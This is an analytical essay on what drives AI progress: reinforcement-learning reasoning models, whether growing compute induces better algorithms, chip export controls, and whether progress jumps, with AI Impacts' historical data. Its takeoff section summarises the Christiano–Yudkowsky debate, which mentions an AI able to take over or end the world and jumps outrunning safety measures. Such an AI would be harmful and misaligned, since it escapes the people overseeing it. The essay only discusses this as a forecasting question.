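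Suppose a base model solves a hard problem 5% of the time. In 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds only 0.1% of the time, the chance falls to 6%, and the model would need about 3,300 attempts to reach 96%. Cheap computing can partly make up for a weak model by making more attempts affordable, but a model that never succeeds would still have no successes to learn from.

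All three inputs were in place by 2024, mostly for other reasons. Companies had built strong base models to sell as chatbots. Mathematicians had written contest problems for students, and programmers had written tests to catch their own mistakes. Competition for chatbot customers had made models cheap to run. According to Stanford's AI Index, the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

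OpenAI released the first of these models, o1-preview, in September 2024. It published charts in which accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each answer, but it kept its method and most of the model's reasoning steps secret. DeepSeek and Alibaba released previews of their own reasoning models in November, and Google followed in December. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, both published detailed reports on theirs. Anthropic released one in February.

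OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, so the goal was not an independent discovery. Zhao and colleagues, writing about their own company's model among others, say the later models "adopted similar strategies" to OpenAI's.

DeepSeek and Moonshot developed their methods more independently. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used. Both teams mainly rewarded correct final answers, and neither used the elaborate search through partial solutions that many outsiders suspected was behind o1. Their reports came out on the same day, so neither team could have learned this from the other's report. In Reichenbach's terms, o1 was a common cause that set both teams to work at the same time, but each found much of the method without the other.

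DeepSeek's results also show how much the base model mattered. In one experiment, reinforcement learning alone raised DeepSeek-V3's score on a difficult mathematics exam from 15.6% to 71.0%, while a much smaller model, with 32 billion connections, reached only 47% with the same approach. DeepSeek put the cost of this stage at $294,000 and that of the base model's final training run at about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments, but the last step was evidently cheap for anyone who already had the rest, which is why so many laboratories could follow within months.

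If OpenAI had not released o1, another laboratory would probably have shown the same result within a year or two. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning on mathematics, and the other inputs were widely available. Laboratories' reasoning models would have appeared further apart, since no single announcement would have prompted everyone to start.

Once the approach worked, it induced new inputs. Training now required huge numbers of long answers, so text generation became a bottleneck. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network connecting DeepSeek's chips would limit V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user, even if everything else were perfect. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take two and a half minutes. With the much faster links in Nvidia's newer systems, the theoretical limit is about 1,200 tokens a second, which cuts the time to roughly eight seconds. Google's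 2026 chip for running models addresses the same bottleneck, and the purchased environments address a shortage of checkable tasks.

### Luck, money and inducement

Even after 2012, much was unplanned. Nobody designed neural networks to work with 4-bit numbers, but they turned out to work well enough with them, and the largest part of Dally's gain depends on that. Google built its first TPU before transformers existed, and in 2016 the word-by-word networks that transformers would soon replace took up 29% of the chip's time. Later TPUs suited transformers well because transformers, like those earlier networks, consist mostly of matrix multiplication. Vaswani and colleagues tested the transformer on translation and grammatical analysis, and did not mention chatbots among their aims.

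Money is a more serious rival explanation to inducement. Nvidia's sales of datacentre chips grew from $339 million in its 2016 financial year to $115 billion in 2025. With so much money coming in as a shared cause, chips, data and methods might all have improved quickly even if the people working on each had ignored the others.

A boom can explain why there was more of everything, but not why engineers designed chips to use fewer digits per number, compute exponentials faster or set aside enough fast memory for a reasoning model's notes. Google also began the TPU in 2013, before most of the boom, to avoid spending money on new datacentres.

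The objection is harder to answer on timing. With a tenth of the money, Nvidia might have made the same design choices but taken several more years to sell the chips. The boom would then explain much of why the inputs arrived so soon after one another, even if inducement explains why they fit together. Inducement and the boom are also hard to separate, because investors paid for more chips and data partly in response to AlexNet and ChatGPT, which had shown what the existing ones could do.

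The export rules come closest to separating these explanations, because they made one input, chips, worse for reasons unrelated to the technology while money kept flowing into AI. DeepSeek's engineers changed how they divided work between chips, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to the slower links between those chips. A funding boom alone would not have led the engineers to make that change.

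## Whether growing compute brings forth better algorithms

The export rules were an exception. For most of AI's recent history, the supply of computing grew and methods improved every year. If more compute leads people to better algorithms, cheap chips explain a good deal of why methods appear when the hardware for them does, but they explain much less if the two merely rise together.

### Three routes from compute to algorithms

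Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a network will help, so they train models with and without it. A laboratory with more chips can therefore try more ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments.

More compute also lets a lab test methods at a realistic size, which is useful because some methods help only at large scale and others only at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

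Growing compute also raises the reward for finding a better method. A change that cuts the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7 would save about $3,650 on a $5,000 training run and $36.5 million on a $50 million one, so a laboratory planning the larger run could afford to pay several people for years to find it.

More compute induces innovation in the plainest sense only by raising the reward for finding better algorithms. It also allows more experiments, which make invention easier whatever the motive. Where a method is useful only at scale, more compute may put to use an idea that already existed.

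*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argues indirectly that compute drives much of the progress in algorithms. In chess engines, and in programs for two kinds of hard logical and planning problem, better algorithms have contributed about as much as better hardware. We should expect this rough match if faster chips let people run more experiments or adopt methods that used to be too slow, but we would have no reason to expect it if the progress came from flashes of theoretical insight. Epoch AI recommends accepting this conclusion only tentatively.

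### The case for a common cause

Money and talent could be driving both the growth in compute and the improvement in algorithms. Investors pay for chips and for researchers, and good researchers go where the chips are. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the efficiency of training methods has improved about threefold a year, the staff of leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. These rates are so similar that a statistician could attribute the better methods to either the chips or the staff and get nearly the same fit, which makes the cause hard to identify.

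One reply is that if something as general as economic growth set the pace, other technologies should have improved as fast as computing, and very few have. This is evidence against a general cause, but not against a boom confined to AI. The chess engines are better evidence against that explanation, since they improved for decades without such a boom. Still, the evidence covers only a handful of fields, and "about as much" is an imprecise comparison.

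Another approach is to estimate how much computing each innovation took, as Barnett (2025) did for a catalogue of innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Among those that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled every year, which fits the idea that compute makes new methods possible. But half of the catalogue could have been developed by developers limited to the amount of computing OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips.

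So a shortage of compute would not have prevented half of these inventions, but it might have removed the reason to look for them. Barnett's caps show what researchers could have done with less compute, but are little evidence of whether they would have tried.

### Small gains on small models

The best direct evidence comes from training old and new designs side by side. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had made language model training more efficient. They started from an earlier estimate that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

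Gundlach and colleagues measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing an old method would need to match it. Most researchers treat this gain as a single number, but Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with the size of the training run. If the old method uses C operations, the new one needs only C/f(C) to do as well, where f(C) might be 5 for a small run and 500 for a large one.

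The first experiments were ablations, which remove one component at a time. They replaced newer components of a transformer with 3.6 million connections with older ones and measured how much more computing the network needed to predict text equally well. Using an older formula for the artificial neurons raised the computing needed by a factor of 1.17, an older way of marking word order by 1.44, and an older way of keeping numbers within range by 1.87. Changing the schedule for slowing down the learning made almost no difference.

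The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from the transformer itself, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the network that transformers replaced, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T's engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates what the modern engine contributes on its own.

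Adding published estimates for three things the researchers couldn't test well (mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into pieces) brings the total to about 76×, which is still about 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

### Large gains on large ones

To look for the rest, they trained each design at a range of sizes. The older network was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. For each design they fitted the curve

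L − 1.9 = a · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and 1.9 is the part of the loss they treated as unavoidable. C is the number of operations used in training, a is a constant, and α (alpha) is how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. They found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The transformer's lead therefore widens with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. On these curves, every hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies this ratio by about 3.6. The components researchers added to transformers since 2017 made little difference to α, which was 0.089 without them.

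Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the effect of another change, which grows with scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, advised developers to spend most of any extra computing on bigger models. With 100 times the compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022 a DeepMind team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about equally, which means about tenfold each for the same increase in compute. The two rules perform almost alike at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but their results diverge in larger runs.

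Stretching all these curves to the size of a typical notable model in 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360×.

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total gain. The shares are in logarithms because the gains multiply. 352 × 3.7 is about 1,300, and multiplying that by 2.6 gives the total, apart from rounding. For a small run of 10¹⁶ operations, however, the whole decade's progress may have been only about 20×, less than the 32× that chips would gain in ten years under Moore's law.

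### How far the curves can stretch

The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters and, by the usual rule of thumb, took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. The final experiments ran for three days on eight GPUs. All results beyond this scale are extrapolated, including the 3,360× figure, which is for training runs about 60,000 times larger.

Small errors in α lead to very large errors in the total over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two values of α a quarter larger or smaller, while keeping the curve at its measured height at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17× to over two million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so their ranking is more reliable than the size of the total.

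The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs in that time. Better settings for the LSTM at each size might narrow the gap.

Epoch AI suggests instead that much of the progress came from data. Developers now heavily filter and rewrite their training text, and they train small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT, an early model trained this way, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, so they can't rule this out.

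Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests that the 88% figure may instead understate how much of the progress depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues assigned mixtures of experts a fixed gain of 2×, but two other studies put the gain at 7× and 20× for large runs, and both found that it grows with compute.

Even if the main finding is right, it concerns how much a method helps once it exists, not why anyone invented it. The transformer has been public since 2017, and a laboratory that trained a bigger one every year would have recorded steady "algorithmic progress" over the LSTM without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

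### Did growing compute call these methods forth?

Cunningham and colleagues take up the question of invention in an appendix. Economists usually write C = A · T, where C now stands for a model's capability, A for the quality of algorithms and T for training compute. They then work out A by dividing capability by compute. Cunningham and colleagues regard Gundlach's results as conclusive evidence that this formula is wrong, and propose an extreme alternative:

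C = min(A, T) · T

The function min(A, T) takes the smaller of the two, so better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them.

| A | T | Capability if C = A · T | Capability if C = min(A, T) · T | "Progress" measured as C/T under the second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

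Between the first two rows, algorithms become a hundred times better, with no effect. In the last two rows, the algorithms stay the same, but measured progress rises a hundredfold because compute has caught up. If compute stopped growing, capability would stop at T², however good the algorithms became.

On that reading, a world short of compute might have many good algorithms that nobody can run. Cunningham and colleagues ask why we don't live in such a world. They answer that researchers have no reason to look for an algorithm that would be useful only on machines they can't afford, and couldn't check that it worked. Perhaps researchers found methods that favour large runs because they expected large runs. This would be an example of what Acemoglu calls directed technical change. If compute were fixed for a long time, research might turn towards getting more out of small runs, as university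 laboratories already do to some extent.

The suggestion is plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues do not test it, and the two main cases give conflicting evidence. Chinchilla fits the suggestion well. Kaplan's team went wrong partly because its models were too small to reveal the mistake, and DeepMind corrected it by training more than 400 models, some with over 16 billion parameters. Few laboratories could have paid for those training runs much earlier, and few would have had a reason to do them.

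The transformer is a weaker example of growing compute bringing forth a better algorithm. Its inventors designed it for parallel chips, but training it on only eight of them for three and a half days was enough to beat the best translation systems of 2017. They could test it at a modest size, where it was already useful. Its huge advantage at larger scales seems to have had little to do with why they developed it.

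Even so, growing compute would probably have led researchers to the transformer before long. Forethought argues that scale makes such methods harder to miss. If a well-built transformer is 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM in a large run, a badly built one might still be 100 times as efficient, and researchers would notice. In a small run, a well-built transformer is eight times as efficient, and a badly built one might be no better than the LSTM. Growing compute could therefore limit how late people find a method, even if it has little to do with who first thinks of it.

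### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The supply of experiments matters less if thought can replace them. A researcher with few chips might choose experiments more carefully, or learn from small ones. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, this time researchers and the computing they use for research.

Suppose researchers and computing contribute equally to a laboratory's work, and the laboratory loses four fifths of its research computing. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is 2.58, its effective research effort falls by 46%. If σ is close to zero, it falls by 80%, because most of the researchers are left waiting for results.

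Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, got roughly those two answers from the same data. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then estimated how much the ratio of compute to staff changed when the price of compute fell relative to wages. When they measured compute in operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes. When they measured it in experiments the size of the latest models, the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make compute and researchers perfect complements.

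An invented example shows how the same facts can give both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories respond by buying 100 times as much of it per researcher. The quantity of compute has risen hundredfold after a tenfold fall in price, so σ is 2. But if the largest models have also grown 100-fold, each researcher can run the same number of full-sized experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages. When σ is calculated from experiments instead, it is 0, because the higher price has not reduced the number each researcher runs.

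The right count depends on whether researchers need experiments near full size, which the regression can't determine. Whitfill and Wu note some evidence against the first version. If it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but it did. The second version has worse data, because they had no figures for research compute and assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments, so the estimate depends on how staff numbers changed.

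The first estimate is also less robust than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1. Using only the years from 2020 gave 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1. They nonetheless say that their checks left both results qualitatively the same.

The distinction between researchers and compute is fading. Whitfill and Wu could reasonably assume that AI systems did little research before 2025. In July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Some compute now supplies research labour directly. This is another way for compute to lead to better algorithms, and it hardly existed in the period the data cover.

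### When chips became scarce

If abundant compute leads researchers to develop methods that use it, scarce compute should lead them to develop methods that save it. The American export controls, which began in October 2022, are the closest thing to a test of this, and DeepSeek is the usual example. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. That December, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with about a tenth of the training compute.

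Part of that saving would have come anyway. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold saving takes about two years, and if they improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now guesses, it takes one. DeepSeek's model came five months after Meta's, so it was ahead of the trend, though partly because Meta had deliberately kept its design simple. Checking which of DeepSeek's methods were also used where chips were plentiful helps show what chip scarcity added.

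| DeepSeek's method | What it saves | Laboratories with ample chips |
|---|---|---|
| Not splitting single layers between chips during training | Traffic over the H800's slower links | Meta split layers between chips to train Llama 3.1 |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic for each word | Google researchers published a very large one in 2017 |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | Arithmetic and memory | Inflection AI, an American company, did this on 5,000 H100s in 2023 |
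| Multi-head latent attention, which compresses a model's notes on earlier words | Memory when the model is running | Google and Meta used a simpler method for the same purpose |

Only the method in the top row, which gets around the slower links, is clearly a response to the export rules. The others save resources that every laboratory wants to save. Scarcity may have made DeepSeek try harder at them and combine them sooner, while Meta could accept some waste in exchange for a simpler training run. But Google worked on mixtures of experts even though it had no shortage.

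DeepSeek's methods don't look like the small-run research that Cunningham and colleagues expect from a world with fixed compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) observes that the company's most important innovations work best at scale. This is probably because DeepSeek was only relatively short of compute. It trained V3 with roughly ten times the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, and it had good reason to expect more. A proper test of the prediction would need a lab whose compute had stopped growing and whose researchers expected it to stay fixed.

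A shortage can also redirect research while slowing it down. In a comment on *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, one reader guesses that with the same researchers and a fifth of the compute, algorithms would improve about half as fast. The figure comes from an assumed formula (with σ equal to 1), so it deserves little weight. Even so, the controls could have slowed DeepSeek's progress considerably despite its ingenuity, and nobody knows what methods it would have found with ten times the chips.

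### Better algorithms also raise spending on compute

Soon after DeepSeek's R1 became famous in January 2025, Epoch AI argued that efficient methods would increase the demand for chips, although many commentators expected them to reduce it. Epoch AI gave two reasons. A better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same money buys a more capable model. It also makes AI services cheaper, so people use more of them, especially where AI can replace something expensive such as human labour.

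The effect on total compute depends on how strongly buyers respond. Suppose a new method halves the compute a task requires. Total compute falls by 30% if buyers then do 1.4 times as many tasks, but doubles if they do four times as many.

As computing has become cheaper, the share of income spent on it has sometimes risen and sometimes fallen. The cost of a calculation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006, and America's spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of national income in 2000. The share then fell even though computers kept getting cheaper, perhaps because most people already had what they needed. In AI, spending on compute has risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. Epoch AI is right that this refutes the idea that efficiency always reduces investment, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the rise, since cheaper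 chips and eager investors could also have caused it.

Epoch AI also points out that DeepSeek's main innovations should improve even the largest models, so they gave richer laboratories a reason to buy more chips. If that is right, causation runs in both directions, as it does between chipmakers and their customers in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. It also undermines the simplest evidence that compute drives algorithms, which is that the two rise together, because they would do so even if extra compute had never helped anyone find a better method.

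### What would settle it

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues describe one in which a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and staff, then compare their results. Since this would be expensive, they suggest using AI systems in place of some of the people. The laboratory could also take the cheaper step of asking its managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

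To separate the three routes, the experiment would have to vary more than total compute. Some teams could get ten times the compute with a limit on the size of any single run, which would measure the value of more experiments. Others could get the same increase without the limit, and any further gain would come from larger runs. To test the reward, the experiment would leave the remaining teams' compute unchanged and vary what they expect. The laboratory would tell half of them that it plans to use their method in a run a thousand times larger, and the other half that it plans to use it in a small one. If the first half came up with methods that scale better, growing compute would be inducing those methods, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

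A trial of a few months would mostly catch small improvements, whereas most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed came from a large one, the transformer. AI systems would be even worse subjects in this respect. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which AI systems at first found, at little cost, ways to speed up the training of a small model, but had nearly run out of them after a few thousand dollars of attempts.

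For the rare large inventions, the best evidence is probably in the laboratories' own records. These could show when somebody first proposed each method they adopted, at what size it first beat the old one, and what computing budget its inventors expected at the time. An idea that sat unused for years until the budget grew was not induced by that growth. One that nobody proposed until a larger budget was on the way may have been, though new staff often arrive with new budgets. Late chip deliveries would help to separate the effect of compute from that of staff, because an unexpected delay takes away compute while the researchers stay. If people at the delayed laboratories proposed fewer new methods, or turned to ones that suit small runs, the delay would be the reason.

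## Whether induced inputs make progress jump or keep it smooth

If growing compute prompts people to find methods that use it, compute and methods will arrive close together more often than they would by chance. Each leap can also be smaller, because the sooner people find a method, the less unused compute has built up.

### The delay sets the size of the jump

In a simple illustrative model, compute grows fourfold a year, but the current method can't use more than a certain amount. Once compute reaches that limit, progress stops until someone finds a new method. Compute keeps growing in the meantime, so a new method that arrives L years after that can immediately use 4^L times as much as the old one could.

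| Delay before the new method | Jump in usable compute |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.12× |
| 6 months | 2× |
| 1 year | 4× |
| 3 years | 64× |
| 5 years | 1,024× |

Three years after compute reaches the limit, developers can use 64 times as much of it whether the new method took six months or the full three years. With the shorter delay, usable compute doubles at once and then grows steadily, while with the longer one it stays flat for three years and then jumps 64-fold.

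This assumes that the new method can use all the available compute. If it raises the limit on usable compute only 16-fold, a three-year delay produces a 16-fold jump, and available compute is still four times what the method can use. If every later method also takes three years and raises the limit 16-fold, usable compute grows by an average of only 2.5-fold a year, and the ratio of available to usable compute quadruples with each round.

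A jump in usable compute also produces a much smaller jump in ability. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to transformers, multiplying compute by 64 removes about a third of the avoidable error in predicting text, and doubling compute removes 6%.

Suppose that a method, a dataset and a chip each bring a fourfold improvement, and that the gains multiply. They produce a 64-fold jump if they are released together, or three fourfold steps if they are released years apart. Inducement brings inputs together, but it produces the 64-fold jump only if each input has improved fourfold before anyone combines it with the others. People who respond quickly are responding to small improvements, and three inputs that each improve by 10% give a joint gain of only 33%.

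Progress can also jump when the inputs arrive at different times. If the worst input sets the limit, the whole fourfold gain comes when the last of the three improves.

### Fast, slow and unrelated arrivals

The delay depends on how strongly people respond to idle compute. Suppose that when compute first reaches the limit, suitable methods arrive at random at a rate of one every two years. Under chance alignment, the rate stays the same however much compute is idle. The probability of waiting more than L years is e^(−L/2), and since the jump is 4^L,

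P(jump > x) = x^(−0.36)

Under inducement, the idle compute makes a new method more valuable, so more people look for one. If the rate of arrival rises in proportion to compute,

P(jump > x) = e^(−0.36(x − 1))

The second probability shrinks much faster as x grows. The table also includes a weaker response, in which the rate doubles each time compute quadruples.

| Response to idle compute | Jump over 2× | Jump over 16× | Jump over 64× |
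|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance alignment) | 78% | 37% | 22% |
| Rate doubles when compute quadruples | 74% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Rate quadruples when compute quadruples | 70% | 0.4% | Almost never |

Even the weaker response eliminates most of the largest jumps but leaves small ones nearly as common. So when inputs are induced quickly, frequent small gains add up to fairly steady progress.

Slow or blocked inducement produces rare, large gains. If a method depends on knowledge that takes at least three years to acquire, every jump is at least 64-fold, however many people try. At this rate of growth, the mean lag of about five years that Popp found for energy patents would produce a roughly 900-fold jump, though AI researchers can probably respond faster.

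Chance alignment produces irregular gains of any size. In the first row, about a fifth of the jumps are smaller than twofold and about a fifth are larger than 64-fold. So a long run of small gains would be evidence of inducement, but one large jump could come from either chance or a slow response.

### Jumps despite strong inducement

Progress sometimes jumps even when people respond quickly to an inducement, and one cause is a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they could not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize for the first crossing, so people had a strong inducement to try. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown won it in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*,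 calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane could have flown that far, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the ships.

Intercontinental missiles had to cause a jump in speed, given when they first crossed the ocean. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so to go that far it must begin that unpowered stretch at about 7,000 knots, many times the speed of 1950s planes. Grace notes that people could have predicted the jump by tracking the rising speed of rockets.

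Secrecy can also produce a jump, at least for outsiders. If a laboratory improves a method privately for a year while its usable compute grows fourfold, everyone else sees a fourfold jump when the method is released. Rivals can't respond to a method they haven't heard of, so secrecy delays the inputs that the method would have induced. In October 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, assessed the pace of progress at Anthropic. According to Globaia, METR's figure was higher than the one Anthropic had published, mainly because it included newer models that the company had not released.

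A third cause of jumps is the lifting of a restriction. If a government banned large training runs for two years while chipmakers carried on as before, developers would have 16 times as much compute when the ban ended. The real figure would probably be lower, because chipmakers would sell fewer chips during the ban. *Takeoff* means the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a jump could carry AI past what existing safety measures and laws can handle. A jump would also give developers less chance to use one generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

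### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about jumps in AI progress is between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study AI's dangers. Christiano argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He called this a "slow" takeoff, though doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the usual rate.

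His main reason is competition. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a less capable AI that would still transform the world, and collected the profits in the meantime. Each partial advance pays for itself, so developers make it as soon as they can. In the model's terms, developers put so much effort into using idle inputs that the delay stays short.

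In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate about the essay, Yudkowsky replies that an AI with 95% of the necessary technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. A nuclear reactor's output depends on how many new fissions each fission causes, on average. If the number is 0.999, the reaction has almost died out after 10,000 generations, and if it is 1.001, the reaction has grown about 22,000-fold.

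Yudkowsky also doubts that early versions would earn enough to attract the competition. He argues that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little to the economy. Investors would have no reason to put trillions of dollars into such systems, and the decisive AI could be a prototype from one laboratory that had combined ideas its rivals missed. His example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which astonished specialists in 2020.

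The two also disagree about what to learn from human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are built much like ours, but chimpanzees have almost no technology. Christiano argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for making technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for usefulness and will take any general ability as early as it helps. Yudkowsky replies that a fairly small number of genetic changes made our ancestors able to do a huge range of new things, so small changes with huge effects must be possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

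Christiano treats AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a special case because individual programmers had written the earlier programs before a large laboratory spent far more on the problem. He expects such jumps in progress to be rare in a field that already gets enormous investment, because people have already made the easy improvements. He also argues that if a worthless prototype could suddenly become powerful enough to end the world, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky disagrees, because regulation might stop the products but wouldn't stop the prototype.

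Whether a field is crowded depends on how broadly it is defined. Image recognition was crowded in 2012, but hardly anyone in it was trying deep neural networks. AlexNet's wide lead supports Yudkowsky's view that a crowded field can miss something important, but other teams quickly overtook it, as Christiano's view that such omissions won't last would predict.

The same disagreement extends to approaches nobody has invented yet. *Foom and Doom 1*, a 2025 post, argues that a new kind of AI may need very little research to go from seeming irrelevant to far exceeding human ability. One reader replied that Christiano's points apply to new approaches too, because once an approach does anything impressive, others will notice it and start investing.

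One of Christiano's own forecasts suggests that rivals can take longer to close a gap than he expected. In 2021 he thought competitors would erode Nvidia's large markup on its chips. Google had already been making its own AI chips for six years, and the possible profits were enormous. Yet Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 65% in its 2022 financial year to 75% in its 2025 financial year.

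Gradual progress can still be very fast. Christiano imagines AI doubling the speed of AI research in a year, then again in six months, then in three. If that pattern continued, all the doublings would fit within two years. He is also not certain that progress will be gradual. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

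### What caused the jumps of the past

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, is the most systematic attempt to find out how often technological progress jumps. Its researchers collected suggestions of sudden advances and looked for historical data on related measures of progress. They ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives.

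They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a record had been rising by two a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make them confident in it.

Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one. Because the researchers looked for trends with jumps, they regard their figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Large, robust jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend.

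| Event | What changed | Likely reason for the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure rose from 13 to 62.5 metres | Unclear; even taller pyramids soon followed |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Short messages took hours instead of over a week | A new technology crossed the ocean |
| *Great Eastern*, late 1850s | About five times as heavy as any earlier ship | One engineer's ambition; too little demand |
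| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Restored the link after the first cable failed | Mostly a long wait for financial support |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Shells reached an altitude of 42 km | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About four times as fast as a liner | Range threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Far longer span than earlier bridges | New design theory; perhaps an unusually valuable crossing |
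| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight; earlier explosives reached about twice | New physics, huge spending and a threshold |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | Range threshold |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a superconductor, 1987 | Carried current without resistance at above 90 kelvin | Unexpected class of material |

Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors support Yudkowsky best. By the time physicists understood that a nuclear bomb was possible, it was already worth spending a fortune on one, so nobody had had time to build weaker versions. The accepted theory of superconductors seemed to rule out any that worked above about 30 kelvin, so people had little reason to look for them.

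Several other cases fit Christiano's view that jumps happen where few people are competing. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years, and the Paris Gun was inaccurate and carried a small shell. Sixteen of the trends tracked product features, such as a ship's size, that were not the product's main purpose. These averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Nuclear weapons jumped in power for their weight, but not clearly in the cost of a given explosion. Grace asks whether trends jump less when people try harder to improve them, but the survey didn't measure effort.

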